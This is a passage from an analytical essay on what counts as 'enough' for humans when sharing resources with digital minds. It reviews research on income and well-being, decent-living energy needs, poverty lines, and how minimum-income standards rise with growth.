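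Crisp suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. If the woman already has enough, she has no priority when she needs the ageing treatment, and it is hard to see why she would have any when she needs antibiotics. Most people would reject that conclusion about antibiotics. Someone who wants to keep the threshold fixed could say that we owe her the medicine as a matter of rescue, but the humans would then still need a larger share.

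People may also struggle to stay content in practice. Sparrow expects that someone with a life expectancy of 110 will resent those who expect to reach 150, and may regret for life that they didn't wait for a better treatment. Advocates of enhancement make acceptance harder by encouraging people to be dissatisfied with their limits. New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* makes the related objection to Frankfurt that people who live amid obscene wealth may refuse to be content with what is enough. If the threshold depended only on their feelings, it could keep rising for no good reason. Frankfurt's standard of *reasonable* contentment limits this, since resenting another being's extra forty years is a weaker reason for a claim than wanting to avoid one's own death.

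### Posthuman options in the minimum

Bostrom and Shulman include access to "posthuman" paths of development in the first of their three minimal levels, alongside a fantastically good life. Someone with a fantastically good human life but no way to become posthuman would fall short of their stated minimum. No human in 1990 had that option, so this part of the minimum depends on technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold.

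Bostrom and Shulman write of people "being given" options to change themselves. On the simplest reading, this means that nobody may stop them, which takes hardly any resources and which even a firm believer in a fixed threshold could accept as a matter of liberty. But "being given" suggests that somebody has to provide the options, and an option that no human can afford would be worth very little.

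How much the minimum requires then depends greatly on whether it covers a single change or a lifetime of keeping up. Suppose a human chooses to become an upload, a digital copy of their mind that carries on in their place. If uploads need only 0.1 units a year, like the digital minds in the toy economy, uploading reduces what humans need. But Bostrom and Shulman also mention that uploaded humans could think orders of magnitude faster. An upload running a thousand times faster might need 100 units a year, the same as the fast assistant. If all 100 humans chose this, they would need 1% of resources. If digital minds then became faster still, a right to keep up with them would require even more.

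People who change may also come to depend on the change. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because a neural implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and the implant stops working, they could be worse off than if they had never had it. A minimum that includes posthuman options should therefore cover maintenance, and preferably a way to reverse the change.

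The most defensible version is probably a right to one well-supported change, with enough afterwards to live well as the new kind of being. This gives people a real choice without counting every later advance by someone else as a new shortage for them. The resources this requires aren't fixed, because the new kind of being may have a higher threshold.

### Which thresholds settle

Whether a threshold keeps rising depends on what drives it. The table assumes that technology and wealth continue to grow.

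| Standard for humans | What raises the cost | Does it settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction of average income | Any rise in the average | No |
| Keeping up with the most capable minds | Each advance those minds make | No, unless they stop advancing |
| Full participation in a society shared with digital minds | Faster or more complex institutions | Only if institutions stay usable by humans |
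| Respectability among humans | Changes in what ordinary humans own | Yes, if human customs settle |
| Escape from curable harms | Each new cure | Yes, once medicine can cure everything, though the last cures may cost most |
| Capacities within the present human range | New ways to bring people up to the best human levels | Yes, near the top of that range |
| Reasonable contentment with money | New ways for money to relieve serious unhappiness | Yes, once more money would relieve little |

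Meeting a threshold that keeps rising can still take a shrinking share of resources, provided that the threshold rises more slowly than total wealth. A threshold that eventually stops rising can require a great many resources if it stops late. Participation is the hardest standard to classify, because the resources it requires depend on how digital minds design the institutions they share with humans. For example, a court that keeps one slow courtroom open for human cases could spare each human from needing 100 units for a fast assistant.

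## Measurements of what a good human life takes

Researchers have measured what a good human life takes in two quite different ways. Psychologists and economists ask people how much they earn and how they feel, and look for an income beyond which more money stops helping. Energy researchers list the things a decent life requires and work out how much energy it would take to provide them for everybody. (Official poverty lines and household budgets, which put a price on a basket of goods, fall somewhere in between.)

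### The dispute over $75,000

The most famous figure comes from Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents said whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, worry and sadness during much of the previous day. They also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

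Ladder scores rose steadily with income. Daily emotions also improved, but only up to a household income of about $75,000 a year. This well-known figure is imprecise because it is the midpoint of an income bracket. People earning $90,000 to $120,000 felt no worse than people earning more, so the levelling-off must have happened in the bracket below, $60,000 to $90,000.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that average well-being rose with the logarithm of household income, and that the slope was practically the same above $80,000 as below it. He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, using a smartphone app that asked "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. They answered on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Killingsworth suspected that the plateau in the earlier survey came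 from its yes-or-no questions. More than 80% of answers from better-off people were as positive as those questions allowed, so the survey could not have registered much further improvement.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with Barbara Mellers as a go-between. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people at different levels of happiness. Among the least happy 15% or so, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all after that. Among people in the middle, it rose steadily. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The three researchers concluded that the 2010 questions had measured unhappiness, and that the plateau was real but applied only to unhappy people.

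This fits Frankfurt's account of having enough money surprisingly well. The reanalysis suggests heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression as examples of the misery that remains above $100,000, and Frankfurt's example of a failed marriage is similar. So the clearest threshold in these data appears among the people whose lives are going worst, and it is a threshold for having enough money rather than for having a good life.

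All these effects are small. Killingsworth and colleagues put the gap in median happiness between households on $15,000 and on $250,000 at about five points out of 100. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, spending a day alone went with a drop in positive feelings about seven times as large as the gain from a roughly fourfold difference in income. (They caution that respondents reported loneliness and feelings for the same day, which may exaggerate the link.)

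In the smartphone study, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the association between income and well-being. This doesn't prove that richer people are happier because they feel more in control, since happy people may simply feel more in control. But if it is the reason, giving humans wealth without power, in a world where digital minds make the decisions, could do much less for them than the same wealth does now.

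### Logarithms and plateaus

A plateau means that income above some level adds nothing to well-being, whereas on a logarithmic curve equal *percentage* increases in income keep adding equal amounts. Killingsworth gives the example of households on $20,000, $60,000 and $180,000. Each step triples income, so the expected difference in well-being is the same, although the first step is $40,000 and the second is $120,000. By the same rule, an extra $10,000 adds about eight times as much to well-being for a household on $20,000 as for one on $200,000.

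On a graph with income in dollars, a logarithmic curve gets so flat that it looks like a plateau. Kahneman and Deaton warn against mistaking it for one, an error that had led people to conclude that economic growth doesn't improve life evaluation in rich countries. The plateau they found in daily emotions doesn't depend on the scale, because people in the top two income brackets felt the same.

Whether well-being plateaus as income rises matters a lot for Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that the split is more than 90% as good for humans as having everything. With a plateau, humans could lose nothing. But Killingsworth's overall slope is 0.113 standard deviations of well-being per unit of the natural logarithm of income. At that slope, having a ten-thousandth of a fortune instead of all of it would lower average well-being by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance between a person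 in the middle of today's distribution and one at the 15th percentile. This extrapolates very far beyond the data, but the loss isn't obviously trivial. Whether it is less than 10% depends on where zero well-being lies, which a scale from "very bad" to "very good" doesn't identify.

A sufficientarian needs neither a plateau nor a logarithmic curve. In the caviar case, sufficientarians already treat a benefit to the well-off as less urgent although it is just as large. (Nielsen's defence of the negative thesis is an exception, since a curve that kept rising would be awkward for it.)

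A change in the *kind* of benefit would be more useful for placing a threshold, and there is some evidence of one. Killingsworth found that higher income was comparatively strongly associated with fewer negative feelings below $80,000 and with more positive feelings above it. If relief from suffering has a stronger claim than added enjoyment, then the reasons for giving people money change somewhere around a middle-class American income, even though well-being rises smoothly through that range. The evidence doesn't show exactly where the change happens, because Killingsworth took the $80,000 dividing line from the earlier debate.

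### Further up the income scale

Researchers had mostly looked for a plateau in well-being at an income of around $75,000, or its later equivalent of $100,000. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Bennedsen (2024) instead fitted two straight lines to well-being and log income, tried the break between them at different incomes, and kept the one that left the smallest errors. The best break lay between $175,000 and $250,000, and the line above it was flat for both happy and unhappy people.

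These are the same smartphone data that had shown happiness rising without limit, so the answer depends heavily on how the analyst fits a line to them. Only about 9% of the sample had household incomes of $250,000 or more, and the app recorded high incomes in wide brackets. Bennedsen assumes exactly one break and says that a definite conclusion would need more research.

Killingsworth has since compared the life satisfaction of the 33,000 working adults with that of two much richer groups from older studies, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These were millionaires around the world and people from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy groups close to 6. The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and the middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

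The comparison uses different samples from different decades, and the Forbes group had only 49 members. It concerns satisfaction with life, whereas Bennedsen's plateau is in moment-to-moment feelings, so both findings could be right. The comparison also doesn't show that money caused the difference. Lottery winners give better evidence about cause because luck decides who gets the money, and large prizes seem to leave people more satisfied with their lives for years.

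Wealth may also affect well-being differently from income. CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness* reports that the multimillionaires had assets of $3 million to $7.9 million, and that people earning about $500,000 a year rated their lives above 5, but lower than the multimillionaires did. Yet at a return of 4%, those assets would yield only $120,000 to $316,000 a year. Owning a fortune may be better than earning a high income, or the groups may differ in other ways; Killingsworth calls the question open. The answer matters for dividing resources between humans and digital minds, because a guaranteed share of the world's resources is more like owning a fortune than having a well-paid job.

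### Richer and poorer places

Nearly all of this comes from the United States. Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018) made the widest search for plateaus in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, using Gallup interviews with 1.7 million people. For each region, they looked for the income at which ladder scores and daily emotions stop improving. Worldwide, life evaluation levelled off at $95,000 a year, positive feelings at $60,000 and negative feelings at $75,000. The table gives some of their results for life evaluation.

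| Region | Median income | Income where life evaluation levels off | Ladder score at that income | Respondents above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3,294 | $40,000 | 6.0 | 0.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $7,507 | $35,000 | 7.6 | 1.1% |
| Eastern Europe and the Balkans | $14,513 | $45,000 | 6.9 | 1.0% |
| East Asia | $18,343 | $110,000 | 7.0 | 1.3% |
| Western Europe and Scandinavia | $37,535 | $100,000 | 7.8 | 2.5% |
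| Northern America | $48,524 | $105,000 | 8.0 | 10.0% |

Ray, in *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, calls these figures household incomes, which is easy to misread. Jebb and colleagues divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it. For a family of four, the worldwide figure of $95,000 corresponds to an actual household income of $190,000, close to Bennedsen's break.

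Reaching a plateau doesn't necessarily mean having enough. In the column of ladder scores, more money stops helping at about 6 out of 10 in sub-Saharan Africa and at about 8 in Northern America. An African household on $40,000 has presumably run into problems that private money doesn't fix, such as bad roads or unreliable hospitals. It would be perverse to tell its members that they have enough because more income no longer makes them happier.

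The exact levels are uncertain because few people anywhere have incomes above them, and the test in sub-Saharan Africa uses data from 686 respondents. The levels also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. For negative feelings in Western Europe, a flexible curve levelled off at $95,000. Jebb and colleagues thought it was fitting noise, so they used a smoother curve, which levelled off at $50,000.

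In several regions, life evaluation was lower above the turning point. In East Asia, it dropped from 7.0 to 6.6. According to Ray, the researchers suspect that the drop is caused by the workload and responsibility behind high incomes rather than the money itself. If so, the drop is no reason to keep humans' share of resources small, since nobody would have to work long hours to get it.

Other studies disagree about whether the curve flattens. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, which draws on five surveys, finds that life satisfaction levels off at an income of €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in the UK, but levels off only partly in Australia and the US. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports that extra income adds less and less to well-being but always adds something. *Economic development and emotional well-being*,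 a study of 33 European countries, finds that both daily emotions and life satisfaction improve as a country's economy grows.

Measured well-being also depends a good deal on which questions researchers ask. The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first results in 2025, surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. It asked about happiness, life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest. People in richer countries tended to report more financial security and better lives overall, but several middle-income countries did better on meaning and relationships. People in different cultures may use the same scale differently, and a single wave of interviews can't show what causes what. Even so, the results suggest that flourishing in this broader sense doesn't require a rich country's income.

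People with hardly any money can be as satisfied with their lives as the rich. HCPLive's *Cash and Contentment* (2004) reports that life satisfaction averaged 5.8 out of 7 among the richest Americans, and was the same among Inuit in the Arctic and among Maasai living without electricity or running water in Kenya. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 members of Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites worldwide. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and four sites scored above 8, as high as the happiest rich countries, although estimated cash income was mostly below $1,000 a year per person.

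Cash income leaves out the food people grow, catch or gather, and the land they do it on, so dollar figures understate these communities' resources. Adaptive preferences are also a worry, since someone who has watched half their siblings die in childhood can still be content. But the surveys do show that people can be very content on very little money. People in these communities are also useful to each other and run many of their own affairs, and humans might lose both of these in a world shared with digital minds.

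### Money for an ideal life

Income surveys can measure only how satisfied people are with what they have. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 respondents what they would want if they could have anything. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains the method. Respondents pictured their "absolutely ideal life" and then chose among hypothetical lotteries with the same odds but different prizes. The prizes started at $10,000 and went up by factors of ten to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

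Between 8% and 39% of respondents, depending on the country, chose the top prize, though everyone should have chosen it if human wants were unlimited. In 86% of countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. The United States is an outlier. Most Americans wanted at least €95 million, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

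$10 million spread over forty years without interest is $250,000 a year, again close to Bennedsen's plateau. The agreement may be a coincidence, because prizes that differ by a factor of ten give only a very rough idea of what people want. The prizes are also hypothetical, and nobody knows whether winners would stay satisfied with them.

Economists objected that earlier American data had already shown wants to be insatiable. In that survey, people said which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, analyzed the full dataset of 11,865 respondents. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, reports that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial proportion had none. The list of goods is short, as reviewers complained, but only about half of respondents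 said they wanted a lot of money when asked directly.

The people who chose $100 billion might never have enough to meet a contentment standard. But they were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help other people, and wanting money for good causes doesn't show that one's own life lacks anything. Their general values were no more altruistic than other people's, though, so perhaps they were only justifying the choice. If digital minds made the world as rich as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, a ten-thousandth of that wealth might cover even $100 billion for everyone.

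### Decent living in things and energy

Happiness surveys miss deprivations that people have got used to. Rao and Min (2018), in *Decent Living Standards*, avoid this by listing material conditions that they think everyone needs for basic well-being, whatever their tastes. A household needs adequate food, a refrigerator, a clean stove, a solid home with enough space, a comfortable temperature, lighting, clothing, running water and a toilet. It also needs access to healthcare, schooling, transport, phones, broadcast media or the internet, and public places where people can meet. Communities can meet these requirements in different ways, for instance with their own foods and building materials.

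The list draws heavily on theories of basic needs and capabilities. It goes well beyond subsistence, including a phone and a bus service so that people can take part in society.

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) estimated the energy needed to meet a standard of this kind. Their assumptions for each person included 15 square metres of living space, about 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of clean water a day, and 4 kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. They also assumed a phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household of four. The total includes the energy for making and running all this, along with hospitals, schools and infrastructure.

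A good human life in 2050 is estimated to take an average of 15.3 gigajoules of final energy per person per year. Final energy is the energy that reaches users after losses in power stations and refineries. The figure ranges from about 13 to 18.4 gigajoules between countries, mostly because of differences in climate and travel. The average is equivalent to leaving about five old 100-watt light bulbs on day and night. The world total would be 149 exajoules a year, roughly what humanity used in the 1960s, when the population was a third of that expected in 2050.

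This minimum assumes that everybody uses the most efficient technology available, buildings are new or thoroughly renovated, and nobody consumes much more than anyone else. With today's cars and houses, the same standard of living would take considerably more.

Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, used estimates of this kind and found that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards with about 30% of current global energy and resource use. The 30% is a share of physical resource use, not of the monetary value of economic output. The finding assumes that production shifts towards what people need and that public services reach everyone.

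### From decent living to the top of the surveys

A rough conversion to money allows a comparison between the requirements for decent living and the incomes in the surveys. If income were proportional to energy and material use, which it need not be, 30% of a world output of around $200 trillion would be about $7,000 a year for each of 8.5 billion people, or $18,000 for an American household of average size. Survey incomes can also be converted to energy. The average American uses about 200 gigajoules of final energy a year, and the average household income in Killingsworth's sample was about $107,000. Energy use usually rises more slowly than income, so scaling it in proportion to income gives an upper estimate for richer households.

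| Standard | Household income per year | Final energy per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Decent living | about $18,000 | 15 GJ |
| More money stops relieving the unhappiest (Killingsworth and colleagues) | $100,000 | up to 190 GJ |
| Average happiness levels off (Bennedsen) | about $200,000 | up to 375 GJ |
| Life satisfaction is still rising (CBS News) | $500,000 or more | up to 940 GJ or more |

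The highest level takes nearly thirty times as much money as decent living and about sixty times as much energy. Part of the energy difference is waste, because the decent-living model assumes the best equipment available, which Americans don't use. An efficient rich household might live equally well on much less energy.

A sufficientarian could defend any of these rows, but for different reasons. The decent living row fits accounts based on basic needs. The $100,000 row fits Frankfurt's question of whether more money would relieve serious unhappiness. The bottom row suits someone who wants humans to have fantastically good lives, although even there the average rating is between 5 and 6 out of 7, and no survey has found an income that reliably produces such a life.

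### Lives nobody has lived yet

The income curves from these surveys describe what money does in a world run by humans, where it buys what humans can make. If more money could buy an end to ageing or a better memory, the curves might start rising again beyond any plateau, just as an extra $10,000 means more in a town with a hospital than in one without.

The scale people use to rate their lives may also shift. A person who rates their life 8 on the ladder is comparing it with the best life they can imagine for themselves. Someone who had met minds with far better lives might imagine a higher top rung and answer 6, although nothing in their own life had changed. The survey would then record a loss that a believer in a fixed threshold would say hadn't happened. The energy estimates are similarly limited because they cover only things that people already use.

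Asking people about imaginary lives reduces this problem a little. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* describes research led by the psychologist Matthew Hornsey, in which people's ideal lifespan was 90 years on average. When they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120. That is well above Crisp's eighty years, and about the age that Jeanne Calment reached. This suggests that many people's idea of enough stays within the human range even when they try to think beyond it. But the respondents were only imagining such a life, and a healthy 119-year-old who had the pill might well want another year.

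## Records of how the standard of enough moves as incomes grow

Poverty lines, opinion polls and household budgets can show how people's idea of a minimum changed as incomes grew, because these records cover long periods, in some cases more than a century. Happiness surveys and energy models mostly measure what people need at one moment.

The elasticity of the threshold is the percentage by which the threshold rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose average income rises by 10% after inflation, from $50,000 to $55,000 a year:

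- If the threshold rises by 5%, from $20,000 to $21,000, its elasticity is 0.5.
- If the threshold rises by 10%, from $20,000 to $22,000, its elasticity is 1.

A threshold that rises only with prices has an income elasticity of 0. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, the threshold rises as incomes grow but becomes a smaller fraction of average income.

### Poverty lines around the world

Governments in poorer countries usually set a poverty line by pricing a basic diet and adding an allowance for clothing, shelter and other needs. Many rich countries set theirs at a fraction of median income, often 50% or 60%. Economists convert these lines into dollars with the same purchasing power everywhere and compare them with what people in each country consume.

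Ravallion, Chen and Sangraula (2009), in *Dollar a Day Revisited*, found that national poverty lines hardly varied with average consumption among the poorest countries, where they averaged $1.25 a day per person. The lines rose clearly only where average consumption was above about $2 a day. In a wider comparison, Ravallion put the average line at $1.25 in the 15 poorest countries and $25 in the 15 richest. The similar lines among the poorest countries suggest a physical minimum, since people need about as much food whatever their neighbours have.

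The flat stretch may not be real, though. In *Societal Poverty*, Jolliffe and Prydz (2017) collected 699 national poverty lines from 107 countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. They inferred the lines from official poverty rates. If a government counts 30% of its people as poor, its line must be the level of consumption that 30% of people fall below. In their data, the lines rose with consumption even among the poorest fifth of countries. They suspect that the flat stretch appeared in earlier work because it was based on only 15 countries.

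Their lines fit quite well with a simple formula of $1 a day plus half of median consumption. The World Bank adopted a version of it in 2018 as its "societal poverty line". In 2017 prices, this line is $1.15 a day plus half the median, or the international extreme poverty line of $2.15 if that is higher. In June 2025 the Bank switched to 2021 prices and raised the international line to $3.00.

The elasticity of the societal line is higher in richer countries. If the line is *a* + *kM*, where *M* is the median, the elasticity is *kM*/(*a* + *kM*). At a median of $3 a day, the line is $2.65, and a 1% rise in the median raises it by 0.57%. The elasticity is 0.81 at a median of $10 a day and 0.96 at $50. As the median rises, the fixed $1.15 makes up a smaller share of the line, so the line ends up close to half the median and rises almost in proportion to it.

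Some countries have clearly raised their poverty lines as they grew, though a comparison between countries can't prove this. Jolliffe and Prydz report that in 2011 India raised its urban line by more than 40% after inflation and China raised its rural line by more than 75%. Nepal raised its line the same year, after keeping it constant for 15 years. Governments seem to leave a line alone for a long time and then raise it a lot, so an elasticity measured over five years could vary widely depending on whether the period includes an increase.

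The increase in the international poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day is poor evidence that standards rose. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), new price data alone would have raised the line to $2.50. Most of the other 50 cents came from poor countries revising their national lines. Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, in *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption*, explain that countries have often done this because their surveys improved. A survey that starts to count meals eaten outside the home records more consumption even though nobody is eating more, and the line has to go up to match. The Bank does think rising standards explain part of the increase in its two lines for middle-income countries, the higher of which went from $6.85 to $8.30 a day.

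### The smallest amount a family needs

From 1946, Gallup repeatedly asked Americans for the smallest amount a family of four needs each week "to get along in this community". Fisher (1995), in *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time?*, reviewed half a dozen analyses of the answers. All of them suggest that the amount rose faster than prices as Americans got richer. Estimates of the rise, after inflation, run from about 0.6 to 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income.

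Fisher finds this especially impressive because it seems to happen almost unconsciously. Respondents don't know what other people told Gallup ten years earlier or what that sum would be worth after inflation, and the question doesn't mention the current standard of living. Yet the answers look as if people had asked themselves what minimum would be suitable by the standards of the day.

"Getting along" takes more money than escaping poverty, so Vaughan, in *Exploring the Use of the Public's Views to Set Income Poverty Thresholds*, used extra Gallup surveys from 1989 that asked for a poverty-level income. Vaughan applied the 1989 ratio between the poverty and "getting along" answers to earlier "getting along" answers, which gave a series of poverty thresholds back to the 1940s. The method assumes that the ratio never changed.

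European surveys use a "minimum income question" to ask people the very lowest monthly income their own household would need to make ends meet. Richer households name larger sums, so a simple average would depend on who answered. Researchers therefore set the threshold at the income where a typical household names exactly what it has. Suppose households with €1,000 a month say they need €1,400, and those with €4,000 say €2,800, so the answer doubles when income quadruples. If the same pattern holds in between, households with €1,960 will say €1,960, making that the threshold.

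In this example, households with four times the income name twice the sum, so the answers have an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to a household's own income. This is not the elasticity of the threshold. If every household's income doubled and people at each income level gave the same answers as before, the threshold would still be €1,960. It rises only when people on a given income name larger sums because others have got richer. If each 1% rise in average income adds 0.3% to the answers at every income level, the threshold rises by 0.3/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6%.

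Between 2004 and 2019, the share of people below this kind of threshold fell in 16 of the 28 countries then in the European Union. In Slovakia it fell from 84% to 28%. The most likely explanation is that incomes near the threshold grew faster than the threshold, which would mean an elasticity below 1. A change in how incomes were distributed could have had the same effect.

### A century of household budgets

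Budget researchers list everything a family needs and then price the list. Fisher describes about 60 American budgets from 1905 to 1960, which Oscar Ornati sorted into three levels: minimum subsistence, minimum adequacy and minimum comfort. Adjusted for inflation, the subsistence budgets almost doubled over that period, and those at the other two levels more than doubled.

In 1908 a subsistence budget for four people covered four rooms and about 22 pounds a week of high-protein food such as meat and milk, but no electricity or transport. By 1960 it covered five rooms, electricity for lights, a refrigerator and an iron, 520 transport fares a year, and almost 55 pounds a week of high-protein food. In 1960 prices, the 1960 subsistence budget cost $2,660, more than the $2,320 of the 1908 *comfort* budget.

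Experts wrote those lists, but in Britain members of the public have written the lists for the Minimum Income Standard since 2008, in discussions run by researchers from Loughborough University. More than 160 groups have taken part, each made up of people from the kind of household under discussion. They imagine walking around the home of a made-up person and decide what that person, rather than they themselves, must have to live with dignity and take part in society. Later groups check the list and can change an item only with a clear reason and general agreement.

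According to the latest edition, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026), a single working-age adult needs £483 a week, including rent, and has to earn £31,500 a year to afford it. A couple with two young children have to earn £77,400 between them. These minimums are high enough that almost every household below 60% of median income, the official British measure of poverty, also falls below the standard.

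Groups have treated home internet as essential for everyone since 2014. In 2024 they added £200 a year for parents and working-age adults, for things like physiotherapy or counselling while waiting for National Health Service treatment, and in 2026 they extended this to pensioners. The 2026 groups also restored a streaming subscription to the budget for working-age adults without children. One participant had felt left out for not knowing what the series *Stranger Things* was, much like the labourer without a linen shirt. Carpets and curtain poles came off the list for families and pensioners because landlords usually provide them in private rented homes.

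The biggest change in 2026, which had little to do with prosperity, was to base every budget on private rent. The groups still thought social housing was good enough for families and pensioners, but decided that nobody could count on getting it. The switch raised the rent in the family budgets by 50%. If digital minds competed with humans for land or electricity, the human minimum could rise in the same way without anybody's standards changing.

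The fuel budget for a single adult fell by 17% in a year, partly because energy prices dropped and partly because the researchers allowed for more efficient boilers. Excluding rent, that person's whole budget rose by 2.3%, less than inflation of 2.8%. The Foundation doesn't estimate an elasticity, and a single year's figures couldn't provide one when prices and the researchers' assumptions are also changing.

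### The estimates side by side

Most of the American estimates in the table come from Fisher's review. The figures for the societal line follow from its formula in 2017 prices.

| Threshold | Place and period | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Official poverty line | United States | 0 by design |
| "Get along" answers, Kilpatrick's estimate | United States, 1957–71 | 0.6 |
| "Get along" answers, Leveson's estimate | United States, 1947–73 | 0.65–0.67 |
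| "Get along" answers, Vaughan's estimate using income before tax | United States, 1947–89 | 0.65 |
| "Get along" answers, Vaughan's estimate using income after tax | United States, 1947–89 | 0.80 |
| "Get along" answers, Rainwater's estimate | United States, 1950–86 | 1.0 |
| Minimum subsistence budgets | United States, 1905–60 | 0.75 |
| Minimum adequacy budgets | United States, 1905–60 | 0.88 |
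| Minimum comfort budgets | United States, 1905–60 | 1.0 |
| Societal poverty line, median of $3 a day | World Bank formula | 0.57 |
| Societal poverty line, median of $50 a day | World Bank formula | 0.96 |
| Fixed fraction of median income | Many rich countries | 1 by design |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from how researchers measure income. Vaughan's two estimates use the same answers from the same years, but the elasticity is higher for after-tax income because that income grew more slowly, so the same rise in the threshold is larger relative to it. Rainwater used average answers, whereas Kilpatrick and Leveson used medians, and the income measures also differed. Fisher thinks these differences may explain much of the gap between their results.

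The three budget levels are easier to compare, because Kilpatrick estimated all of them with the same measure of income over the same years. More generous budgets rose faster, and the comfort budget kept pace with average income. This fits Sen's contrast between nourishment and social life. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to guarantee humans a fantastically good life with a shrinking share of resources, because if even modest comfort had an elasticity of 1, a much higher standard might too.

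But generosity can't be the whole explanation. Rainwater found that "get along" answers were close to the minimum adequacy budgets, which have an elasticity of 0.88, yet most of the Gallup estimates are lower. The periods differ, and perhaps experts raise their standards faster than the public does. An elasticity anywhere from 0.6 to 1 seems plausible for a threshold that people set by their own judgment.

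### What makes the threshold rise

The lists of goods are the best evidence for distinguishing the three causes of a rising threshold: necessary capabilities cost more, more capabilities count as necessary, and new cures appear. Spending on fares and broadband mostly pays for things people have always done, such as getting to work and keeping in touch, but now do differently. The fifth room and the extra meat look more like higher standards, while the refrigerator is hard to classify.

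New cures hardly appear in the lists. The British budgets include a modern retinal scan at the optician's, but the National Health Service pays for most treatment, so a new cancer drug doesn't raise the income a household needs. Poverty lines based on food, clothing and shelter miss such treatments too. The elasticities therefore probably understate how fast the *total* resources needed for a decent life have risen, and they would be a poor guide to the cost of something like a treatment for ageing.

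Answers to Gallup's question and the minimum income question combine the effects of all three causes in a single sum. They also reflect habit, since people used to a higher income may find it hard to imagine managing on less. A line fixed at half the median income gives no evidence about causes, because it rises with the median even if nobody's needs change.

### Politics in the official lines

The official American poverty line rises only with prices. Its income elasticity is zero because officials decided not to raise it further, although the public's idea of a minimum kept rising. The United States also has a Supplemental Poverty Measure, whose threshold is now based on 83% of what households near the middle spend on a bundle of basics, according to the National Academies' *An Updated Measure of Poverty* (2023). The Census Bureau added internet service to the bundle in 2021, according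 to the same report.

The choice between these measures affects a lot of public spending. FREOPP's *It's Time to Rethink the Meaning of Poverty* cites an estimate by Kevin Corinth of the American Enterprise Institute that switching to the supplemental measure could effectively raise the poverty line by 34% within ten years. Over a decade, that would add $47 billion to spending on food aid and $78 billion to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The added spending gives a government a reason to keep the line low, whatever it thinks people need.

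International poverty lines are political as well. Moatsos (2025) notes in *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* that a commission advised the World Bank to leave its line unchanged until 2030, and that the Bank has changed it twice since. Household budgets written by members of the public are freer of such pressures, but governments can ignore them. In 2026, British out-of-work benefits gave a single adult about a quarter of what the Minimum Income Standard requires after housing costs. Similarly, digital minds might agree with humans on what humans need and still not provide it.

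### Much faster growth and richer neighbours

All these records come from periods of modest growth. If subsistence budgets almost doubled with an elasticity of 0.75, average American income must have grown to roughly two and a half times its 1905 level by 1960. Shulman and Bostrom consider growth of many orders of magnitude. With that much growth, the elasticity might fall towards zero once people had everything they could think of wanting, as the surveys about ideal lives suggest it would for many of them. It might also approach 1, as it does in the World Bank's formula. We can't tell from the data which is more likely.

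The speed of growth could matter too. The economist Margaret Reid told Congress in 1955 that people hold on to a benchmark for poverty for quite a while, and that she was thinking of shifts over about 20 years. If the world's wealth grew a hundredfold in a decade, people's idea of enough might take a generation to catch up, and a human share that seemed generous at first could later seem too small.

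The hardest thing to predict is whose income people would compare their own with. Berthoud (2012), in *Calibrating a cross-European poverty line*, used measures of deprivation to see whether Europeans judge poverty by their own country's standards or by Europe's. Comparisons across Europe mattered more than the usual national poverty lines imply. So people can take richer foreigners as a standard, at least when the foreigners are other Europeans. (Berthoud adds that the choice of standard is as much a political issue as an empirical one.)

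Under the split, human incomes and total wealth could grow at very different rates. If humans compared themselves only with each other, their threshold would depend only on human incomes. If they compared themselves with the digital minds, the threshold would rise as fast as the digital minds' wealth if the elasticity were 1. We can't tell from the existing surveys which comparison humans would make, because all the respondents lived among other humans.

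## Calculations of how large a share humans would need

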